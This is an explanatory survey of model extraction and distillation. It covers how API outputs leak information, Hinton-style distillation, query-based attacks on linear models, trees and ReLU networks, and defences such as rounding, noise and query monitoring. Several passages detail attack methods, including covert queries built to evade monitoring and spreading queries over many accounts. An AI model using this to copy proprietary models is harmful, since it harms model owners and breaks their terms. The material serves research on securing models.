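# Model extraction and distillation: copying AI models through query access

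## What a model API gives away, and what copying a model means

Model extraction means using a model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or reproduce its behaviour. Most commercial AI models run on their providers' computers. Customers use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs without having a copy of the model. Each output still reveals some information about the model. With enough outputs, a customer can sometimes calculate numbers inside the model or, far more often, train a second model to behave like it. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

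Developers routinely distil their own models. Distillation became a political issue when US companies accused Chinese competitors of breaching their terms of service by distilling their models, as Anthropic did in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). People still disagree about whether unauthorised distillation is theft.

### What a query returns

A model API's output depends on the kind of model. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, and its API may return only the most likely label. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists four more detailed kinds of output: the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely labels, the scores of all labels, and the raw numbers used to compute them. More output generally makes copying easier. An embedding model returns a vector, a list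 of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents a text or an image. Search software can compare these vectors to find similar items.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some APIs offer more than the text. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes an option that adds the log probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. Another setting lets the customer raise or lower the raw score of chosen tokens before the model picks one. Microsoft documentation from the period of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models listed both options as unavailable for reasoning models.

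Reasoning models write a long step-by-step text, the reasoning trace, before they answer, and providers have become less willing to show it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full trace, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. A separate model writes the summary, the newest models omit it by default, and requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise describes optional summaries and no access to the raw reasoning.

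### Logits and the softmax function

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training that determine what it outputs. A large language model has billions of them. For every token that could come next, the model uses its parameters to compute a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

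$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and has to continue "The cat sat on the". It computes a logit of 6 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". At $T = 1$, the exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 411.8. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
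|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 0.980 | −0.02 | 0.629 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.231 |
| moon | 0 | 0.002 | −6.02 | 0.140 |

The log probabilities differ by the same amounts as the logits (4 and 2). Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a customer who sees all the log probabilities knows the logits up to one unknown constant. If the API returns only text, the customer learns only that the model wrote "mat".

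### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, each example a classifier learns from has one hard label, such as "dog". A trained model outputs a probability for each possible label. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a model gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.9 for dog, 0.06 for wolf, 0.02 for fox and $10^{-10}$ for turtle. Probabilities used as training targets are called soft labels. These ones show that a dog looks more like a wolf than like a turtle, which the hard label does not. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small models to match the soft labels of large ones and called the method distillation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed groups of models into single ones by matching logits.

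The difficulty is that the informative probabilities are often tiny, so getting them wrong hardly changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Hinton and colleagues' answer was to raise the temperature. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, as the last column of the table shows. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. Where the correct answers are known, a second term rewards the student for getting them right:

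$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ is the hard label, with 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. $H(a, b)$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed $a$ is lowest when $b$ equals $a$. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small weight $w$ on the hard label. The corrections from the soft term shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

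Two students of the toy model show what the soft term adds. One has the teacher's logits exactly, and the other has those of "sofa" and "moon" the wrong way round. Both give "mat" a probability of 0.98, so the hard label "mat" produces the same loss, 0.02, for each. The soft term tells them apart. At $T = 1$ the second student's soft loss exceeds the first's by 0.03, and at $T = 4$, with the $T^2$ factor, by 0.73. (At very high temperatures the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, once each set has been shifted to average zero, which makes Caruana's technique a special case.)

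Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network's ordinary training used none of the large network's safeguards against overfitting. In a second experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number that had made it too unlikely to answer "3". They chose that correction using the test set, so the figure is a little high, but nearly everything the network learned about 3s came from the soft labels on other digits.

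For language models the same idea applies at each position in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), the loss is an average over the $L$ token positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_k \,\|\, q_k\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other.

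Companies distil their own models mainly to reduce running costs. Training can take months, but every later query has to be fast and cheap, and some models have to fit on a phone. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, an ensemble of ten models, with their predictions averaged, classified 61.1% of audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for one model. A single distilled model reached 60.8% with a tenth of the ensemble's computation. In the same post that accuses its competitors, Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. OpenAI has a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's distillation product.

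### Copying from text alone

A competitor rarely gets the teacher's full probabilities. Even an API that still offers twenty log probabilities per position covers only a small part of a vocabulary that usually runs to many tens of thousands of tokens. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the 2015 distillation method does not work through commercial APIs because they do not expose the right information. He says that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

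In the simpler method, the copier sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the responses and fine-tunes a student on them. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here by raising the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's response. Each of these tokens is a hard label that the teacher sampled from its own distribution. Over very many samples, the average loss is the same as with soft labels at $T = 1$, but the copier needs many queries to get that information. In the toy example, "moon" would appear about once in 412 answers.

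Another weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it can drift further and further from anything it saw in training.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student learns from its own attempts. It tries a task many times, a checker scores the results, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the major gains in capability come from this stage and that another model's text mostly provides a starting point for it. He works at Zyphra, which also distils from other models, so he knows the practice firsthand but also has a stake in it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*,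 also places distilled text early in the process, and adds that this text is very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning. Distillation and reinforcement learning are not fully separate, because a teacher can also write the tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the attempts.

### Four goals for a copy

"Copying a model" can mean different things, and Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals from strictest to loosest. Here, $O$ is the original model and $\hat{O}$ is the copy.

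**Exact extraction** would recover the same architecture and the same value for every parameter. For many networks this is impossible from answers alone, because different parameter values can produce identical answers. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's input and multiplying its output by 3 therefore gives exactly the same result as quadrupling its input and multiplying its output by 1.5. The answers also don't reveal the order of the units within a layer.

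**Functionally equivalent extraction** asks for the most that answers can settle: $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$, whatever the parameters inside.

The goal of **fidelity extraction** is a copy that agrees with the original model on inputs of some chosen kind. Jagielski and colleagues measure this as the probability that the copy $\hat{O}$ and the original $O$ assign the same label, $\Pr[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)]$, including when the original's label is wrong.

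**Task accuracy extraction** is judged by how often the copy predicts the true label $y$, $\Pr[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y]$, whether or not it agrees with the original.

To see the difference between the last two, suppose a spam filter sorts ten messages into spam and not spam and gets messages 9 and 10 wrong.

| Model | Wrong on messages | Accuracy | Fidelity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
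| Copy A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Copy C | none | 100% | 80% |

Copy B is exactly as accurate as the original but disagrees with it on four messages out of ten. Copy C is the best filter but still an imperfect copy. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that the choice of copy depends on the copier's purpose. Someone who wants to stop paying for the API would prefer C. A spammer who wants to practice on a private stand-in (a surrogate model) before attacking the real filter needs A, because A's mistakes are the ones the spammer can exploit in the real filter.

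A developer that distils a rival's language model nearly always wants accuracy in this sense. It wants a student that can write code or solve physics problems, and has no reason to copy the teacher's errors. So a student may get much of its ability from its teacher and still answer many questions differently.

### Stolen weight files and memorised data

An intruder or disloyal employee who steals the file of weights has the exact model, including everything that queries cannot determine, and can use it without training. Preventing this kind of theft requires securing computers and staff, because limits on queries have no effect on it. Someone who copies a model through its API does not take the file, and usually gets an approximation that takes computing power to train.

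Training-data extraction aims to recover the text a model was trained on, rather than to copy the model. Language models memorise some of this text, and an attacker may get them to repeat it, which can expose personal or proprietary material. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes such attacks. The terms overlap in the literature. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model extraction" for recovering training data and stealing valuable prompts, as well as for copying a model's behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to cover only copying a model's behaviour and recovering its parameters.

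### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical proofs show how many queries a copier needs, but only for models that meet the proof's assumptions, and a commercial model may not. In controlled experiments, researchers can compare a copy directly with its original, but the models are often much smaller than the ones now in dispute. Providers' reports cover real services and millions of queries, but a provider sees only the accounts and the traffic, not what the customer later did with the answers. Outsiders rarely get to inspect the logs.

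Forensic tests look for traces of a teacher model in a finished model. They have to rule out innocent explanations, since AI-written text is all over the web and ends up in other developers' training data. Company documents and benchmark trends offer some evidence of how much distillation helped a developer catch up. This is the hardest thing to establish because data, chips and training methods all change at the same time.

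## Proofs and early experiments on how many queries extraction needs

Much of the theory of extraction starts from linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Many spam filters of the early 2000s worked this way. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who can send test messages to such a filter but sees only whether it blocks them.

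If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can work out the weights. The attacker takes a blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted input. When the answer flips, the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature, which halves the interval with every query, finds an input almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers. The attacker then moves this feature one unit away from the boundary and measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer back, since a feature with twice the weight has to move half as far.

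This gives every weight relative to the first one. The attacker can't learn more from the answers, because doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves every answer the same. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and each extra decimal digit of precision takes a few more queries per feature. The proof assumes that the attacker can set every feature freely, has one input of each class to start from, and knows a lower limit on the ratio between any two non-zero weights.

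Real spam filters mostly record whether a word is present or absent, so an attacker can't change a feature gradually. With such yes-or-no features, deciding whether a particular feature can change the answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But a spammer doesn't need to know the filter's weights to get a message through. Lowd and Meek proved that if all word changes count equally, the spammer can efficiently find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

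They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one filter, an attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 261,000 queries to find a disguise, which took a median of 23 word changes. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 25,000 queries and 34 changes. These figures exclude the roughly 16% of runs in which the attack never found a first word that mattered.

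### Solving for the parameters

Commercial prediction services later returned much more than a yes or no. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much easier this made extraction. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

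Here $x$ is the input, $w$ holds one weight for each of the $d$ features, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second form is a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Each feature is on a scale where zero is average. The copier sends three queries.

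| Income, debt | Probability returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The weights are therefore 2 for income and −1 for debt, and the copier can calculate the lender's answer for any other applicant without paying for it. The method assumes that the copier knows the type of model and its input features, and that the probabilities are precise.

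To copy a set of two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner used for training.

With more than two classes, or with a neural network, the equations are no longer linear and the copier has to solve them numerically. One query per parameter was still enough to match multiclass regressions perfectly. But for a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. An exact copy isn't guaranteed, because the numerical method can find a solution that fits the answers but differs from the original on other inputs.

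### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether size is above 40, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Its output changes abruptly between leaves, so there is no smooth equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead identified each leaf by its label and exact confidence value, although in half of the eight trees they tested, many leaves had the same label and confidence as another leaf.

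In their example, a red object of size 50 lands in a certain leaf. The attacker keeps the colour fixed, tries sizes 0 and 100, and gets different leaves. Binary searches show that the leaf changes at 40 and at 60, so the original leaf covers red objects with sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker does the same for colour, then repeats the process from each new leaf until none are left.

If every leaf has a unique name and no numerical interval is narrower than the search precision $\varepsilon$, this recovers the whole tree. For a tree with $m$ leaves, the number of queries is at most of the order of

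$$m\left(d_{\text{cat}}\,k + d_{\text{num}}\,m\log\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{cat}}$ features are categories with $k$ values each and $d_{\text{num}}$ are numbers between 0 and $b$.

BigML, a company that hosted such trees, also accepted queries with features left blank. It answered from the point in the tree where a missing value was needed, which let the attacker work down from the first question, layer by layer. For a tree trained on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Incomplete queries also helped when several leaves shared a name. One tree had 193 leaves and only 28 distinct names, and the attack still matched it on all tested inputs.

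Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, would be harder to copy than single trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) introduced algorithms that provably copy single trees, random forests and boosted trees with perfect fidelity, with bounds on the number of queries needed.

### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services. Each copy matched its original on all tested inputs.

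| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult income | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

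At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying the most expensive of its four models cost 15 cents. The attackers spent most of the time waiting for the services to respond. By default, Amazon sorted numerical inputs into bins before the model used them, a step it only partly documented. The attackers found the bin edges by searching for the input values at which the output changed, then solved the equations as before. The models were tiny by current standards, but the attackers copied them through the same interfaces that paying customers used.

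### Returning only labels, or rounded probabilities

An obvious defense is to return only labels, without probabilities. In the loan example, the labels would show only that the model predicts the first two applicants will repay and the third will default, which is consistent with infinitely many sets of weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction was still possible without probabilities but took many more queries. Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. A more efficient adaptive method trained a rough copy, queried the inputs about which that copy was least certain, and retrained it. After 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs.

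When the model returned only labels, extracting multiclass regressions took about 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as when it returned probabilities. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test data, and choosing the queries carefully hardly helped. If the service charges per query, an attacker might do as well to keep paying for it as to copy it. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), researchers who extracted ReLU networks exactly also regarded labels-only output as a defence, because their methods needed the raw scores.

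Rounding the returned probabilities gives limited protection. If the lender had returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the copier would have calculated weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. The copy's probabilities would be slightly off, but the line between predicted repayment and default would hardly move. In the experiments on multiclass regressions, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Most of the classification trees were more sensitive, because the attack tells leaves apart by their confidence values and rounding can make those values identical. Rounding the confidence made no difference for trees that predict a number, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

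### Extraction as active learning

The adaptive method comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose the labels of points between 0 and 1 switch from negative to positive at some unknown threshold. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand labels if the points are random, but about ten if the learner chooses them by binary search.

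Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that any active-learning algorithm that can query arbitrary inputs is already an extraction attack. The API supplies the labels, and the attack needs the same number of queries as the algorithm. This assumes that the attacker knows what family of models the target belongs to. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, the number of queries grows roughly as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. In their experiment, copying a classifier with 64 features to within an error of 0.0001 took 900 queries that returned only labels, or 9 cents at Amazon's price.

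The connection also shows why adding random errors is a poor defence. Suppose the provider gives a wrong label with probability at most $\rho$, below one half, and draws the error afresh each time. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the attack needed $q$ queries without errors, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that it succeeds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ after

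$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. With $q = 900$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about two million. A more efficient algorithm needed only 36,546 in practice, at a cost of $3.65. Meanwhile honest customers would be getting the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Errors that depend on the input are harder to average away. One such defence draws a slightly different classifier for every query, so answers near the decision boundary can be wrong more often than right. It defeated the active-learning attacks, but an ordinary learner that did not choose its queries adaptively still copied the model. *Model Privacy* (2025) finds that an owner can protect a model with very small errors if they are correlated across answers, provided the owner knows the attacker's learning algorithm, which owners rarely do.

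### Networks that are provably hard to copy

By contrast, Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer neural networks that provably resist functionally equivalent extraction, even when the API returns logits. If each input feature can take $p$ values, a network of width $3k$ with at least $k$ input features can require on the order of $p^k$ queries. For 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so with $k = 10$ a network only 30 units wide can require about $10^{24}$ queries. The network outputs zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the possible inputs. Until a query lands on one of those inputs, the attacker can't distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero.

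They also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. Both proofs concern the worst case. The bound on queries also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can, for example, measure the chip's power consumption.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result from Das and others about deep networks with random weights and yes-or-no inputs and outputs. If a learner uses the data only through noisy averages, the number of examples it needs to learn such a network grows exponentially with the network's depth. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, uses data in this way.

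These hardness results do not protect a model from someone who only wants a copy that is useful on ordinary inputs. A copy of the 30-unit network that always outputs zero would be wrong on about one input in $10^{24}$, so it would not be functionally equivalent, but almost no customer would notice. Ordinary photographs are also a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that this makes fidelity on natural data much easier to achieve than equivalence everywhere. A trained network, unlike a random one, has also learned regularities that a copier's own data and pre-trained models may already contain. The hardness proofs matter more to someone who needs certainty about every input, such as a copier worried about a hidden response to a rare trigger.

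### Defences that only watch the queries

A provider could leave the model's answers unchanged and monitor for customers whose queries resemble an attack. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asked whether such monitoring can be provably secure. He calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from reverse engineering the model. His main theorem shows that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

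The theorem assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, an assumption that is unproved but widely used in cryptography. The task is to find a hidden set of positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string and a bit that indicates whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but that bit is sometimes wrong. Karchmer assumes the problem is hard even for algorithms that run in subexponential time.

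The attack builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which shows how to learn about a function through queries that tell an efficient observer nothing beyond what random examples would have shown. Such queries can pass for innocent traffic. The disguise helps only when random examples are not enough to learn the model, because otherwise a copier can send the kinds of queries ordinary customers send. Karchmer also describes how monitoring could make a model provably secure if attackers can only send queries that look ordinary and learning from ordinary queries is computationally hard. The theorem does not cover evidence outside the queries, such as payment details shared by many accounts.

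A distiller can also look like an ordinary user by spreading queries over many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much this helps when training a student model on the answers. It bounds the gap between the student's average loss on the collected answers and its average loss on fresh ones. With $K$ accounts making $T$ queries each, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so going from one account to 100 makes it ten times smaller.

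Their proposed defence reuses random numbers across accounts. In the simplest case, a model that generates outputs without a prompt, every account gets the same first output, the same second output and so on. A hundred accounts then yield no more data than one, and the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A customer with a single account still gets independent outputs from the unchanged model. The proof assumes that the loss has an upper limit, and the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate also requires the student to come from a model family that meets a standard complexity condition. For models that take prompts, Diao and colleagues propose sharing random numbers only between similar queries, so the defence would hinder a distiller less if it used its accounts to ask about different subjects.

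## Experiments that recover a network's exact parameters

A logistic regression's parameters are easy to recover because the same linear equation holds for every input. A neural network built from ReLUs follows different linear equations in different parts of its input space. An attacker who finds where the equation changes can use those points to work out the weights.

### Kinks in the output

Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias, for each neuron. The neuron's ReLU then passes on the total or outputs zero, so for any input every neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its layers combine into one linear formula, $f(x)=\Gamma x+\beta$. When a neuron switches, the formula changes and the output has a kink. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe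 a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons whose input space splits into 18 regions, with a linear formula in each.

An input that puts a neuron's total at exactly zero is a critical point of that neuron. Suppose the target has two inputs and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-4)+1$$

The attacker knows this form but none of the five numbers. Holding $x_2$ at 0, the attacker tries four values of $x_1$.

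| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

The slope is 0 between the first two points and 6 between the last two. The lines through each pair cross at $x_1=2$, where they predict an output of 1. A query there returns 1, which confirms the kink. Starting from the point (2, 0), the attacker now varies $x_2$ instead. The output stays at 1 when $x_2$ falls to −1 and rises to 4 when $x_2$ is 1, so the slope changes by 3. The neuron's weight on $x_1$ must therefore be twice its weight on $x_2$. If the attacker calls the weights 1 and 0.5, the bias has to be −2 for the total to be zero at (2, 0), and the copy is

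$$\hat f(x_1,x_2)=6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+0.5x_2-2)+1$$

This is the same function with different parameters, so the attacker loses nothing. The neuron's weights and bias are half the original's, and its outgoing weight is double. The attacker can never detect this kind of positive rescaling from the network's answers.

A negative factor instead gives the mirror-image neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1-x_2+4)$, which has its kinks in the same places, with slope changes of the same size, but is on where the original is off. In the example, the sign is clear from which side is flat, because the neuron is off there. In a larger network, other neurons add slope on both sides. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, swapping a neuron for its mirror image changes the output near the kink only by a linear term, which the other neurons could also have produced. Researchers therefore split the work into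 signature recovery, which finds each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor, and sign recovery, which finds whether that factor is positive or negative.

### Removing one layer at a time

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) built an attack on deeper networks this way. They credit Milli and colleagues (2019) with a method for networks with one hidden layer, which assumed that the attacker could query slopes directly. They credit Jagielski and colleagues with a practical version that estimates the slopes from outputs. Rolnick and Körding (2020) extended the theory to deeper networks, but in practice their method reached only the first two layers and took tens to hundreds of millions of queries.

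Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treat extraction as codebreaking. Like a block cipher, a neural network alternates linear and nonlinear steps. A codebreaker can look for a cipher's secret key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and comparing the results. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to withstand this attack, but nobody designs neural networks to withstand it.

The attacker first looks for critical points along a random line through the input space. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains at least one critical point, and the attacker predicts its position by finding where two lines cross, as in the example. If the network's output there doesn't match the prediction, the interval contains more than one critical point, so the attacker divides it and tries again.

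At each critical point, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along every input. The other neurons don't switch there, so their contributions cancel, leaving the ratios of one neuron's weights. But the line also crosses kinks from deeper layers, for which this calculation gives meaningless ratios. The attacker filters these out by keeping only the ratios that turn up at more than one critical point, since two points from deeper neurons almost never give the same ratios, while two points on the same first-layer neuron do.

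The attacker then recovers the neurons' signs. If the layers shrink enough from one to the next, the attacker can find one input that pushes a chosen neuron slightly above zero and another that pushes it slightly below, without moving the rest of the layer. Only the push that turns the neuron on changes the output. Most networks of practical interest widen somewhere, and there the attacker has to try every combination of signs. That takes few extra queries, but a layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ combinations.

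Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's inputs and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer. The second layer is harder to recover because the attacker can't set its inputs freely. For each input, about half of the first-layer neurons output zero, which hides the weights connecting them to the second layer. The attacker therefore follows the target neuron's kink across the input space, collects critical points where different first-layer neurons are on, and merges the partial results. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

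Rounding errors nearly prevent this from working, because an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer's weights grows to $10^{-4}$ in the second and can make the third unrecoverable. To correct these errors, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use the rough copy to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, search for the true ones nearby and solve for the weights again. This typically reduces the relative error from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$.

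The best-known result in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (2020) is the extraction of a network with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The attack took under an hour and about $2^{21.5}$ queries (3 million, or 30 per parameter). On the range of inputs considered, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, about 0.00000003. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of this size, but the copy's output could be wrong by about 34. The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters.

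### Deeper networks

The exponential search for signs was the first obstacle to be overcome. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a technique called the "neuron wiggle". At a critical point, the attacker makes a small change to the input that moves the target neuron much more than its neighbours, then makes the opposite change. The ReLU blocks one of the two, so the change with the larger effect on the output is probably the one that turns the neuron on. The neighbours' combined effect sometimes masks the target's, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result.

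"Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that found the signs of all the neurons in an image classifier in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The classifier had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, so exhaustive search would have meant $2^{256}$ sign combinations per layer. The experiment assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's signature, which is its weights up to an unknown constant factor. A neuron's sign is whether that factor is positive or negative.

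Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined signature and sign recovery in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that signatures now took nearly all the time, with signs accounting for as little as 0.002% in larger models. For most neurons, 15 wiggles worked as well as 200. For the few whose signs were hard to determine, they proposed trying both signs and seeing which one made the next layer's extraction fail. They extracted a network trained on MNIST digits, with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, in 98 minutes, while earlier methods needed at least 150.

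Foerster and colleagues also found that earlier tests had been too easy. They say the 2020 experiments all used networks trained on random data, although the 2020 paper describes its largest network as trained on MNIST. Extracting a second layer with 4,096 weights took 135 seconds when the network was trained on random data and 4,650 seconds when it was trained on MNIST. Networks trained on real data have many neurons that rarely switch on, and the critical points of those neurons are hard to find. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they stopped after 36 hours, having recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

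Liu and colleagues found two reasons why the attack stalled around the third layer. In deep layers, the critical points often provide too few independent equations, so the solution is wrong, and signatures from even deeper neurons can be mistaken for those in the target layer. They fixed both problems and carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

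Liu and colleagues recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but this figure overstates the attack's success because 93% of all weights in the MNIST network belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The attack recovered every weight that matters on only about three quarters of the input space, where the relative error was below 0.0004. On a network with layers of 16 neurons, the complete attack failed at the seventh layer because of rounding errors.

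### Attacks that see only labels

The 2020 attack fails if the API returns only labels, because it needs numerical outputs to measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* presented the first attack that works from labels alone. It took several hours on one processor core to extract a network of 100,000 parameters. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and it handles only two-class models.

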